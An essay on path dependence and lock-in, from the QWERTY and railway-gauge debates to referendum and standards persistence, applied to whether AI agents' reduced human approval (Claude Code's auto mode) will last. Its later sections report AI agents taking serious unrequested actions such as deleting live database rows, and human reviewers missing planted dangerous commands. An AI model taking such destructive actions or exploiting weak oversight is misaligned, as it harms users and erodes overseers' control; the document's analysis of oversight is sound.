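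Better products usually took the lead. The market leader changed in 17 of the 19 categories. One product overtook another in market share 34 times, and in 88% of those cases it had always been better or had overtaken its rival in quality by that year. Excel, for example, came to the PC in 1987 and overtook Lotus in quality in 1989 and in sales in 1993. On average, a better product took the lead 2.2 years after its quality moved ahead, and it took longer in categories where people share files. A later summary, *Does Quality Win?* (Tellis, Yin and Niraj, 2014), gives the time from entering the market to leading it as three to five years, although Excel took six.

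They even found signs that network effects help good products. Some buyers look closely at quality, and others copy what their colleagues use. If the careful buyers move first, the rest follow them to the better product.

This is the critics' strongest evidence, because it covers many markets and doesn't rely on a single anecdote. But one of its headline figures is misleading. Tellis and colleagues report that market leaders lasted only 3.8 years on average. In nearly every category, the figure behind that average is the number of years of data divided by the number of leaders. The spreadsheet data cover 14 years and two leaders, which gives seven years each. Excel was still ahead when the data ended, so the calculation understates how long its lead lasted. The problem is worse in categories with fewer years of data. Network operating systems had five years of data and two leaders, so their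 average could only be 2.5 years.

One of the changes of leader was also from DOS to Windows, both Microsoft products. Customers got a better product but kept the same supplier, so the example would do little to reassure a company worried about depending on one AI vendor.

Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, found the study impressive but pointed out that it could include only launched products. If firms gave up on better products because an established rival looked unbeatable, those products never appear in the data. Tellis and colleagues replied that several products had entered the market with lower quality than their rivals, but this doesn't answer his objection about better products that were never launched. Ratchford also noted that DOS and Windows had dominated for more than 25 years without being clearly better than the Macintosh or Linux. One would expect network effects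 to be strongest in operating systems, because software makers write programs for the system with the most users.

In another commentary published with Ratchford's, Jennifer Brown and John Morgan observed that a successful platform can use its profits to improve its quality. Suppose that users would get 4 each from platform B and 2 each from platform A, but they all end up on A. If A's owner then spends the profits on improvements until A is worth 5, anyone who compares the two platforms afterward will find that the better one won. Tellis and colleagues found no sign that a large market share led to better reviews a year later, but Brown and Morgan suspect that major improvements take longer than that.

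The balance between quality and popularity may also shift as a product ages. Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, used data on the American video game industry from 1995 to 2007 and confirmed that both matter. But network effects could outweigh quality while a generation of products was growing and after it had matured. This suggests that a better product has its best chance before its generation takes off, and that if it misses that chance it may have to wait for the next generation.

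Even if the better option eventually replaces the worse one, the delay matters more for some practices than for others. A company that uses a worse spreadsheet for four years loses some time, but a company that keeps poor records for four years can never recover what it failed to record.

### David's reply and the railways

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), David complained that his critics' reasoning was circular. He said they assumed that if a market had gone badly wrong, somebody would have made money by putting it right. On that assumption, whatever survives must be about as good as it could be, and no evidence could show otherwise.

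David also disputed who has the burden of proof. Liebowitz and Margolis think anyone who alleges a failure should have to identify a feasible improvement that people passed up. David thought that where network effects are strong, economic theory gives no reason to expect the best option to win, so people who believe it did should have to show it. Both demands are hard to meet, because nobody knows how a rejected option would have developed. Liebowitz and Margolis's test seems better for deciding whether to intervene, since an intervention needs a better option to move people to, but it is a poor test of whether history mattered.

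David's most useful objection concerns costs that build up over time. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so their owners had to repair them before 2000, at a worldwide cost he put at about $300 billion. Patching an old program usually looked cheaper than replacing it, so an owner who compared the two each year might have kept patching and never added up what the original choice was costing. A company could do the same with an awkward log format by paying for one converter after another.

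He thought economists had spent far too long on the keyboard anyway, and suggested cases such as pesticides. Some farmers control pests with insects that eat them, but chemicals drifting from neighbouring fields can kill those insects too. Puffert explains that a farmer may therefore be unable to stop spraying unless the neighbours also stop.

Puffert takes a position between the two camps, and railway gauges are his main example. The coal-cart gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, spread because George Stephenson used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for many others. A rival team had proposed 5 feet 6 inches for the same line. Many engineers today would choose a wider gauge than Stephenson's if they were starting again, but they don't think existing railways are worth converting.

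A larger cost came from having several gauges at once. By the 1870s North America had six in widespread use. Once long-distance traffic grew, the railway companies agreed on a common standard fairly quickly, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. Elsewhere, the separate networks had become too big to convert easily by the time anyone saw the value of joining them. Spain still has its own gauge, which makes trade with the rest of Europe more expensive, but the estimated $5 billion cost of converting has deterred it from changing.

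Puffert doesn't blame the market for this, because the early builders were mostly planning local lines and couldn't foresee a continental network. Liebowitz and Margolis would call it second-degree path dependence, which they regard as ordinary and no challenge to standard economics. But it has imposed costs for well over a century, which matters to people planning for the future. An AI practice could be just as hard to change even if nobody made an avoidable mistake.

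Railways may also provide the best example of a remediable inefficiency. British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the collieries owned many of the old wagons, and the law made the railways either carry them or pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. After the Second World War the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry, and the small wagons soon disappeared.

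Even this case is disputed. Liebowitz and Margolis prefer earlier research by Va Nee Van Vleck, who argued that small wagons suited British conditions. Scott's later work weakens that defence by finding that few customers benefited from small deliveries. Puffert thinks the case probably qualifies as an avoidable failure, but notes that Scott never worked out what it would have cost to change the law sooner.

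### Which AI practices does the criticism cover?

The critics are most convincing when buyers can tell which option is better and a seller gains by moving them to it. Companies choosing between AI models are often in that position, because they can try several on their own work and every supplier wants their business. The critics' argument is weaker for an open interface between agents and other tools. Toolmakers may know that another interface is better, but if nobody owns it, nobody can recover the cost of paying its first users.

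The criticism fits delegation defaults less well. A buyer may notice within a day that an agent which rarely stops for approval gets more done, but could take years to find out how often it does serious damage. Magazine reviewers could judge a spreadsheet by using it, but trying an agent the same way would reveal its speed much more reliably than its rare accidents. If buyers choose agents by what they can easily observe, competition may spread a default that leaves them worse off. A supplier could change that by giving buyers convincing accident figures to compare.

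Much of the benefit of keeping records goes to people other than the buyer and seller of the logging software. A company that keeps detailed logs pays to store them and risks having them used against it in court. A person harmed by its agents may need those logs to prove what happened, but doesn't choose the software or help pay for it. A firm that sells better logging software therefore can't charge the people who would gain most from it. The coal wagons had a similar problem, since the collieries owned them but the railways would have made the savings.

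Liebowitz and Margolis are much more cautious about laws, including those that decide who pays for harm. They write that "in nonmarket contexts less is known", and they accept that bad arrangements may last a long time where people can't make voluntary deals to replace them. They do mention one encouraging result, from Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein's study of how American states passed laws on limited liability companies, a type of business that protects its owners from its debts. The states' laws became more alike, but the earliest version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. The first state to pass a law on AI liability may therefore have less influence on the others than one would expect. The study doesn't settle whether that state could easily change its own law once suppliers and insurers had adapted to it.

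## How quickly have rules and standards set in the past, and how long did they last?

The keyboard, the videocassette and the railway gauge help explain how a practice comes to last, but not how often that happens. People mostly chose to write about these cases after they had won or survived. Estimating how often practices last requires studies that start with many cases and follow the failures as well as the survivors.

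### Why famous cases mislead

Suppose a thousand companies each adopt a new practice in the same year, and each has a 10% chance of dropping it in any later year. The average practice will last ten years, and after fifty years about five will remain. Those five were no harder to drop than the others and lasted only by chance, but a historian who studies them may look for whatever made them hard to abandon.

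Researchers sometimes openly choose cases by their outcome. Tsuchihashi (2014), in *Emergent Process of a Dominant Design*, picked the bicycle partly because its winning design is easy to identify and has kept the same basic architecture for more than 100 years. This is a sensible way to study how a design wins, but not to estimate how likely a new design is to last a century. The figure of three to five years for software products to reach the top of their markets has a milder version of the same problem, because it leaves out products that never got there.

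Stopping a study while many practices are still going can make lifetimes look too short, as it did for software market leaders. Survival analysis avoids this error by calculating the share of surviving cases that end each year. A practice that is still going when the study stops counts as a survivor for every year researchers observed it.

Even a complete list of cases does not show what would have happened otherwise. If a law has been in force for fifty years but would have passed two years later anyway, the vote that passed it may account for only two of those years.

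### Laws that barely passed

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced the history of more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). Each result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%.

Comparing policies that narrowly won a vote with policies that narrowly lost can help show whether winning has a lasting effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. A policy that wins 70% of the vote is more popular than one that gets 30%, so it would be more likely to become law eventually even if it had lost that vote. But a policy that gets 50.5% differs little from one that gets 49.5%, and bad weather in one county could have reversed either result. On average, narrow winners and narrow losers should have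 started with similar support and opposition, so if many more of the winners are in force decades later, the most likely reason is that they won.

Passing raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 and even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies became law in the first years and decades after their defeat, but then the gap levelled off.

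Out of 100 proposals that narrowly passed, about 80 were still law a century later, but about 40 would have been law by then even if they had lost. The vote therefore made a lasting difference in only about 40 cases. Counting all the surviving laws would double the estimated effect.

The explanation that best fits Freitas-Groff's data is that policies last because people stop paying attention to them. Interest in a policy peaks around the time of the vote, and afterwards few people care enough to reopen the question. Policies that affected more people directly, or received more news coverage before the campaign, persisted less. A policy's importance or expense made no clear difference. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters changed their minds after living with a policy, or that policies built up support because the people who benefited organised to defend them, as Pierson's account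 of politics would suggest.

This kind of lock-in is weak, since repeal may be easy once someone gets voters or legislators interested, but it can last a very long time. According to the abstract, many policies are in place, or not, "for reasons unrelated to the electorate's current preferences". For AI, this suggests that an obscure rule about how long companies must keep records could outlast a well-known one about dangerous models.

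Smaller samples of laws passed by Congress and of referendums in other countries showed a similar pattern. But the first decision seems to matter less when politicians can bargain over the details, because a proposal that fails in Congress often passes later in a weaker form. Legislators can easily bargain over a limit on damages for AI accidents, since they can set it at any amount.

The study's main weakness is that it records whether some version of a policy is in force, but not whether anyone enforces it or whether another law has the same effect. It also covers only public decisions, while companies make most choices about deploying AI. Freitas-Groff guesses that company policies last less long than laws, but is very unsure.

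### How long technical standards last

Standards bodies publish formal documents that specify, for example, how devices should encode video. These differ from vendor standards, which may never go through a standards body, but they leave good records. In *Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, Baron, Blind and Pohlmann used those records to track computing and telecommunications standards that six international bodies issued between 1988 and 2008. By 2010, the bodies had withdrawn 367 of the 3,551 standards in the main sample, or about 10%, and about a quarter of the 7,625 in a wider sample.

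How long standards appear to last depends greatly on whether one counts standards or versions. In 2000 the standards bodies withdrew the 1996 version of the MPEG-2 video standard and issued a new one, but equipment built to the new version still worked with older discs and devices. Baron and colleagues call this an upgrade, and they count a standard as replaced only when a standards body withdraws it without a direct successor.

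The main sample covers 36,179 standard-years, where one standard-year is one standard observed for one year. Over that time, the standards bodies withdrew 367 standards, or about 1% a year, and 1,709 versions, or nearly 5% a year. As a rough estimate, if those rates stayed constant, half of all standards would be gone after nearly 70 years and half of all versions after about 15.

The 70-year figure is uncertain because nobody observed any of these standards for more than 22 years. The wider sample also suggests a shorter life. If its standards were observed for ten years on average, as in the main sample, the rate would be about 2.5% a year and half would be gone in just under 30 years. A version probably lasts a decade or two, and the standard behind it several decades.

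Baron and colleagues also examined why some standards last longer. They looked at standards with essential patents, which anyone using the standard without a licence would infringe. Standards bodies replaced 21 of these standards, half the 42 expected from a comparison with similar standards. But the bodies upgraded such standards 350 times, compared with an expected 192.

Patent owners earn money from a standard and so have a reason to keep improving it, but the more frequent upgrades explain only part of the difference. Baron and colleagues take the rest as some evidence of lock-in, because standards bodies work by consensus and a patent owner can resist a replacement that would leave out its technology. Their study is one of the few attempts to separate standards that last because they work from those that last because someone blocks a replacement. It isn't conclusive, since companies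 may seek out standards they expect to last, and matching standards on traits such as technical field and page count can't remove every such difference.

Faster technological change shortens the lives of standards, as Blind found in *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards* (2007). That would put AI standards towards the short end of the range. But official lifetimes can mislead, because a standards body may keep a standard on its books long after most people have stopped using it, and a company may keep using one that the body has withdrawn.

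### When one design takes over

Withdrawal dates show only when a standard ended. Research on dominant designs comes closer to showing how long people had to influence a standard before it became established. A dominant design is the form of a product that most makers and buyers settle on, such as the bicycle with two equal wheels and a chain. Once it emerges, a company with a different design has a much harder time succeeding.

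Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy (2006), in *The emergence of dominant designs*, studied 63 categories of office products and consumer durables. They compiled a history of each category to see whether and when a dominant design emerged, according to Masuda and Haruyama (2024). Their statistical model estimates the chance that a category ever gets a dominant design separately from the time it takes, because some categories never settle on one. A simpler model would assume that all of them eventually do.

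A dominant design was more likely to emerge when companies spent heavily on research, when the product was not radically different from earlier ones, and when inventors found it hard to keep the profits from their inventions. It was also more likely when network effects were weak. This fits poorly with Arthur's model, in which a market tips sooner when the gains from following others are stronger.

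One possible reason is that buyers hold back when choosing the wrong network would be costly, a fear of being stranded that Baron and colleagues describe in their review of the theory. Rival networks may also grow large enough to survive side by side, as the railway gauges did. Or networked products may differ from the others in some other way the model doesn't capture. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that strong network effects will soon produce one winner.

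When a dominant design did emerge, it came sooner if many firms were involved in the product and if the market set the standard rather than a committee. It took longer for radical products. Interfaces for AI agents involve many firms and spread mostly through the market, which suggests that any dominant design would emerge quickly, but agents are also a fairly radical product, which suggests it would take longer.

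The time a design takes to become standard varies widely between products. Karl Drais built the bicycle's ancestor, which riders pushed along with their feet, in 1817. Pedals arrived in the early 1860s, and the design that won, the Safety bicycle, appeared in 1885. By contrast, Masuda and Haruyama found that the share of three Japanese manufacturers' new office projectors with an HDMI video socket rose rapidly, passing 80% in 2011 and reaching 100% in 2013. A part already common in televisions and disc players can evidently become standard in a new product within a few years.

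A dominant design doesn't always last. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) reviews a 1999 study of four technologies by Frenken and two co-authors. Helicopters and microcomputers each converged on one design. Aircraft did so only from 1933 to 1942, and motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949. Their designs then became more varied again because people were using them for a wider range of purposes. The same could happen to AI agents if a design that suits programmers doesn't suit hospitals or banks.

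Murmann and Frenken complain that researchers define "dominant design" differently. One common definition requires a design to win more than half of new sales for at least four years. This excludes a design that led for three years and then collapsed, so short-lived cases are removed before anyone measures how long dominance lasts.

How long a design seems to last also depends on which part of the product researchers study. Makers of hard disk drives moved from removable disks to fixed ones and kept that architecture, while the disks shrank in stages from 14 inches across to 2.5. Someone who studied only disk sizes would see repeated change and miss the architecture that lasted.

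Several researchers think that people can recognise a dominant design only in hindsight, which would make the concept of little use for deciding when to act. Masuda and Haruyama disagree. They tried to forecast when a dominant design for projectors would emerge, using the point where the patent curves for product inventions and manufacturing inventions cross. But they chose a mature product because they could assume it already had a dominant design, so their one successful forecast can't rule out false alarms in markets that never settle.

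### Factories that kept the old layout

The early way of using a technology sometimes lasts for decades before something quite different replaces it. Paul David described one case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), a paper on why electricity took so long to make American factories more productive.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Long shafts wasted power, so owners built compact factories with several floors. When they began to use electricity, many kept this layout and installed an electric motor for each section of shafting, which drove a group of machines. Giving every machine its own motor worked better. Owners could then remove the shafts, build lighter, single-story factories and place the machines in the order that suited the work. They could also stop one department for repairs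 without stopping the rest.

Engineers understood much of this by about 1900, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. But electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and they didn't supply more than half until the early 1920s.

David attributes the delay mainly to the fact that the old factories still worked. An owner with a sound building full of shafts would have had to write it off to get the full benefit of electricity, and for many years that didn't pay. Electricity from power companies was also fairly expensive, and few architects and engineers had experience designing the new kind of factory.

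Factories abandoned the old layout when these conditions changed. Electricity became cheaper relative to other goods after about 1914, and growing industries put up new buildings that had no shafts to preserve. Each project also trained people who could design the next. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and David statistically attributes about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

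Liebowitz and Margolis would probably see no mistake here, since each owner had good reason to wait. The case also involved switching costs far more than network effects. A factory owner could change the layout without waiting for other factories to do the same, and each new building was another chance to do so. An office that gives an AI agent one clerk's job but keeps the old sequence of forms and approvals is like a factory that kept its old layout. In such a case the older way of working persists, and when that ends, the first way of using AI may end with it.

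People remember electrification partly because it eventually changed so much, so it shows that this pattern can happen but not how common it is.

### Can these figures be used for AI?

| Study | What the researchers counted | Time to set | Time it lasted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas-Groff | More than 800 US state policies with close votes | Most reversals of a defeat came in the first years and decades | Vote still made a difference of about 40 points after 100 years | Being in force is not the same as being enforced |
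| Baron and colleagues | 3,551 computing and telecommunications standards | Not covered; the count starts at publication | Roughly 15 years for half of versions; perhaps 30 to 70 for half of standards | Lifetimes extrapolated from at most 22 years; withdrawal may not match use |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Dominant designs in 63 product categories | Varied; sooner with many firms and market-set standards | Not covered | Hard to say exactly when a design becomes dominant |
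| Murmann and Frenken, on the 1999 study | Designs of four technologies | Not covered | 9 years for aircraft and 12 for motorcycles; no figure for helicopters or microcomputers | Only four technologies |
| David | Electric power in US factories | About 40 years to reach half of factory power | Old layout lasted several decades into the electric era | A single famous case |

None of these figures transfers directly to AI. Most depend on how quickly people adopted something and how quickly it wore out. Factory owners waited for buildings to age, whereas companies replace AI models far more often. But not every figure should be shortened in proportion. If old laws survive because nobody is paying attention to them, faster technological change won't necessarily get them repealed sooner.

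The studies cover laws, which take a legislature or a popular vote to change, and standards, which take a committee to withdraw. None covers a practice that one supplier sets for thousands of customers and can change overnight, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default.

A rule or standard that lasts a long time isn't necessarily locked in. Withdrawal records can't show whether users keep a standard because they value it or because they are stuck with it. Only the referendum study compares early choices with cases where the vote narrowly went the other way.

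The figures are still useful as a first guess where the cases are similar. Based on the referendum study, a first guess for a statute on AI liability is that it will last decades, adjusted for how much public attention it gets and how easily legislators can bargain over it. For a version of a formal standard on AI logs, 15 years is a fair starting point, though the pace of change probably makes the figure lower. These studies provide no basis for guessing how long a supplier's permission settings will last.

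## Will letting AI agents act without asking become permanent?

Nobody has yet had time to study how long AI permission settings last, but Claude Code is an early test case. Anthropic has reversed its delegation default and published figures on what users did before the change. The evidence so far suggests that a supplier can change a setting quickly, but that the wider move towards less human approval will be much harder to reverse. This is partly because of lock-in and partly because approving every action seems to have worked badly.

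### How Claude Code's default changed

When Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, a person had to approve every file change and command. Anthropic released auto mode as an optional preview for Team customers on March 24, 2026, and opened it to all Claude Code users on July 10. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and Team plans. It also stopped charging those customers for the extra computation used by auto mode's automatic check, which removed one reason to stay with manual approval.

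Enterprise customers, and companies that use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, kept the old default for about six weeks so that their administrators could review the change. On September 28, Anthropic changed terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan to start in auto mode unless someone had configured another mode. Auto mode went from an optional preview to the general default in just over six months.

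On October 22 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for individual and Team plans. Enterprise customers are still an exception in those apps. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, members of an Enterprise organisation can choose automatic approval, but Anthropic's *Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* lists it as off by default for new tasks. Anthropic has promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing this, and the November entries in its *Release notes* announce no such change. An Enterprise customer's programmers therefore start with the automatic check in Claude Code, but its accounts staff have it in Cowork only if they or an administrator turn it on.

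OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review, and GitHub Copilot has an Autopilot mode that lets the agent continue without stopping for approval.

### What were people catching?

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that people had stopped reading the prompts. In March, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of them. By August, the company put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Anthropic paid for an experiment to find out whether people would notice a harmful command.

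A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

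Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of them, or about 5%. Requiring a person to approve every command as well would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to 89.6%. If these testers are typical, a company would gain almost no protection by restoring the old prompts alongside the automatic check.

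The testers also became less attentive over time. Early in a session they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused only about 5%. Auto mode's rate stayed the same however long the session ran. According to Anthropic, developers could get dozens or even hundreds of the old prompts a day, so many people would have spent much of their time past the 50-prompt mark, where the testers did worst.

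Anthropic chose what this study compared, and it sells the product whose new default the study supports. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. Programmers would probably look harder if their own databases were at stake, though the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. Programmers would have to be more than six times as alert as the testers to match auto mode, so the gap could shrink a good deal without changing which method did better.

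Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, so the manual rate may be higher because those sessions had more that could be damaged.

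Neither comparison includes a person who has to approve only a few important decisions. Such a person might do much better, because Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before it starts work, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Many of the plan rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but people evidently do read the plans.

Plan review may be fading too. Aleinikov (2026) writes in *Claude Code Modes Compared* that most developers used to begin serious work in plan mode, which blocks edits until someone approves a plan, but now usually start in auto mode. This is one engineer's impression, and Aleinikov still recommends plan mode for large rewrites and unfamiliar code. If the impression is right, losing plan review could matter more than losing approval prompts that hardly anyone read.

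### Users moved before the default did

Many users had already moved away from the old default when Anthropic changed it in August. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission, a rule that lets Claude Code run certain commands without asking again. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every command outright. Another 43% had rules for tools such as Python, which have nearly the same effect because a Python program can run any command. The share of users with a standing permission was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and at that pace it would have been close to 60% by August. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

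Standing permissions accumulate because nobody has to renew them. A programmer writes one in a few seconds to get rid of an annoying prompt, and it stays in the settings file until someone deletes it. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules but doesn't remove them, so they apply again as soon as the user goes back to Manual. If Anthropic made Manual the default again, a large share of its users would still have rules that let the agent take many actions without asking. To restore the level of review that new users start with, Anthropic would also have to cancel rules that people wrote for themselves.

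People also let agents do more without approval as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an early 2026 Anthropic study of millions of interactions with AI agents. New users let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

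On that reading, people still supervise the agent, but by interrupting it instead of approving each action. Interrupting works well when a long rewrite is heading in the wrong direction, but it is a poor substitute for approval when an action is quick and permanent, like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. The common reasons for interrupting also had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases people were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

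The rise from 20% to 40% may overstate how much individuals change their minds. People who complete 750 sessions within months are heavy users, and they may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the start. Anthropic also acknowledged that the product required approval by default at the time, so some of the rise could come from people switching to the setting they had always preferred. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that experience makes people want more approval prompts.

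Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's API, and The Decoder reports that no other field made up more than a few per cent. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo many of an agent's mistakes, but people who use agents to send emails or pay invoices often can't. Anthropic says the data it published in August are specific to Claude Code, though it used what it learned from that testing to strengthen auto mode in all its products. So before people in other fields have formed their own habits, they may inherit a default that became normal in work where mistakes are unusually easy to undo.

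### Why the new default may hold better than the old one

Defaults can have large effects even when people are free to change them. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began automatically enrolling new staff in its retirement savings plan, while letting them opt out. Among those hired after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, even though the earlier group had had longer to sign up. Many of the automatically enrolled staff also kept the plan's low default contribution and cautious investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

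*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default shifted choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations. If half of a group would otherwise have chosen that option, an effect of this size would raise the share to about three-quarters. But the results varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default.

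Defaults had more effect when people took them as a recommendation, or as the way things already were. Auto mode fits both descriptions, because Anthropic published safety figures in its favour when it made the change, and new Claude Code users find it already on.

Manual mode was also the default, but many people left it, probably because keeping it meant answering prompts all day, whereas keeping a default pension contribution takes no effort. At five seconds each, a hundred prompts take more than eight minutes, and the interruptions probably waste more time than that. One standing permission could remove most of the prompts.

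Nothing similar pushes people out of auto mode, since most users may go years without a serious accident. A company could stay in auto mode for the same reason that employees kept a contribution rate they would not have picked, even if it would have chosen human approval for its most important systems had anyone asked.

None of these studies measured AI permissions. The size of the effect may be quite different there, because choices about an agent's next command come up far more often than choices about retirement savings. The most direct test would be to count how many people who start in auto mode later switch to Manual and stay there.

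### Utah's fixed steps

Anthropic loosened approval when it judged its evidence good enough, whereas a pilot in Utah set the steps for loosening it in advance. Since October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the system's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

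This has two advantages over a default that a supplier changes on its own. Everyone knows in advance when the next step is due, so there is an obvious time to object. The first 100 cases also provide a record of what physicians would have changed, which is hard to collect once nobody is checking every case.

A fixed count can be too small to reveal rare mistakes. If the AI made a serious error with one patient in 100, there would still be a 37% chance of no serious errors in the first 100 patients. Going 100 patients without one is good evidence only that the error rate is below about 3%, and going 500 is good evidence only that it is below about 0.6%. That may be enough for skin creams, but a company that wanted similar confidence that its agent destroys a database less than once in 10,000 actions would need about 30,000 actions without destroying one. A busy group of agents could complete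 that many in weeks.

A clean record also means little if the reviewers wouldn't notice a mistake. Reviewers who catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands could pass a fairly dangerous agent through every stage. A staged scheme would be safer if someone occasionally planted a known error to test the reviewers, much as Anthropic's vendor did.

Utah's steps, like Claude Code's history, move towards less review. A scheme could also set in advance the error rate at which full review would return, so that nobody would have to win an argument for bringing it back after people had got used to the looser rule.

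### Could approval come back?

Anthropic has already reversed one move towards having Claude Code ask users less. On July 1, 2026, it released a version that continued without an answer if the user didn't respond to a question within 60 seconds. The release notes didn't mention the timer, according to *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026). A user's complaint, filed within hours, drew 384 approving reactions and 143 comments. On July 3 Anthropic made waiting for an answer the default again and kept the timer as an option. Alders had Claude Code compile much of this history, but NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200* confirms the reversal. The same release renamed the mode that asks before most actions from "default" to "Manual", six weeks before that mode stopped being the default on most plans.

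Users can therefore force a supplier to ask them again, at least when the change is new and unpopular. But the timer was only two days old, so hardly anyone could have come to rely on it, whereas companies have already built a good deal on auto mode. Anthropic gives the example of Nuro, a self-driving technology company, which uses auto mode to run research agents overnight and has finished work ready for review by morning. Under the old default, a single approval prompt at 11 p.m. could leave an agent idle until someone arrived to answer it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) makes the same point about agents that run in parallel. If one programmer ran ten agents and each asked for approval every five minutes, a prompt would arrive every 30 seconds on average.

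An administrator at such a company could still turn auto mode off in a minute, but the company would then need to reschedule the work, accept less of it, and find people with the time and skill to check it. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes. The true gain could be smaller, because productive programmers may be the most likely to choose auto mode, but a manager considering giving it up would probably have the 25% figure in mind. Hila's argument that careful users fall behind faster rivals also suggests that companies would be reluctant to turn it off.

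Smaller changes have both added and removed requests for approval. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), Claude Code began asking in early June before it wrote files that can run code, even in a mode that otherwise accepts edits. In September, Anthropic put a two-minute limit on the prompt for dangerous deletions in auto mode. If nobody answers in time, Claude Code refuses the command and carries on working. On November 3, Anthropic added a prompt that appeared before certain tools sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later, it replaced that prompt with an outright refusal of a narrow group of commands, so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop for an answer.

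In the last two cases, Anthropic kept some restriction but no longer made the work wait for a person. A company can therefore require less approval and still limit what agents do. If it is worried about deletions, it might prefer an outright block to a prompt that a tired employee will accept. But it then loses a person's judgement about unusual cases, such as a necessary deletion that looks dangerous or one that only looks routine.

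Claude Code also still asks for approval in some cases. A company can write a rule that makes it ask before using a particular tool, and such rules apply in every mode. If the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An organisation that wanted more human control could require approval for more actions and keep auto mode for the rest.

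Auto mode is likely to last for routine commands because people prefer it, rather than because they are locked in. Even if every company could go back to Manual together, without expense or disruption, most programmers probably still wouldn't want to approve those commands one by one, and based on Anthropic's figures they would be no safer if they did. Lock-in better describes a company that would like a person to approve irreversible actions but has arranged its shifts, staffing and deadlines on the assumption that nobody will. Anthropic's data don't show how many companies are in that position.

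Auto mode in its present form may not last long. The old default lasted about eighteen months on individual plans, and Anthropic could replace the new one just as abruptly. The shift toward fewer permission prompts looks more durable, at least in programming, because users, suppliers and employers all visibly benefit from it.

The clearest evidence against that forecast would be a major supplier restoring approval of each action as the default on its ordinary plans, and most users keeping that setting a year later. If users switched it off within weeks, the forecast would look stronger. The forecast would look weaker if experienced users began choosing to approve more actions without any change in the default, or if insurers or regulators required a person to approve certain actions and companies gave that person enough time to do it properly.

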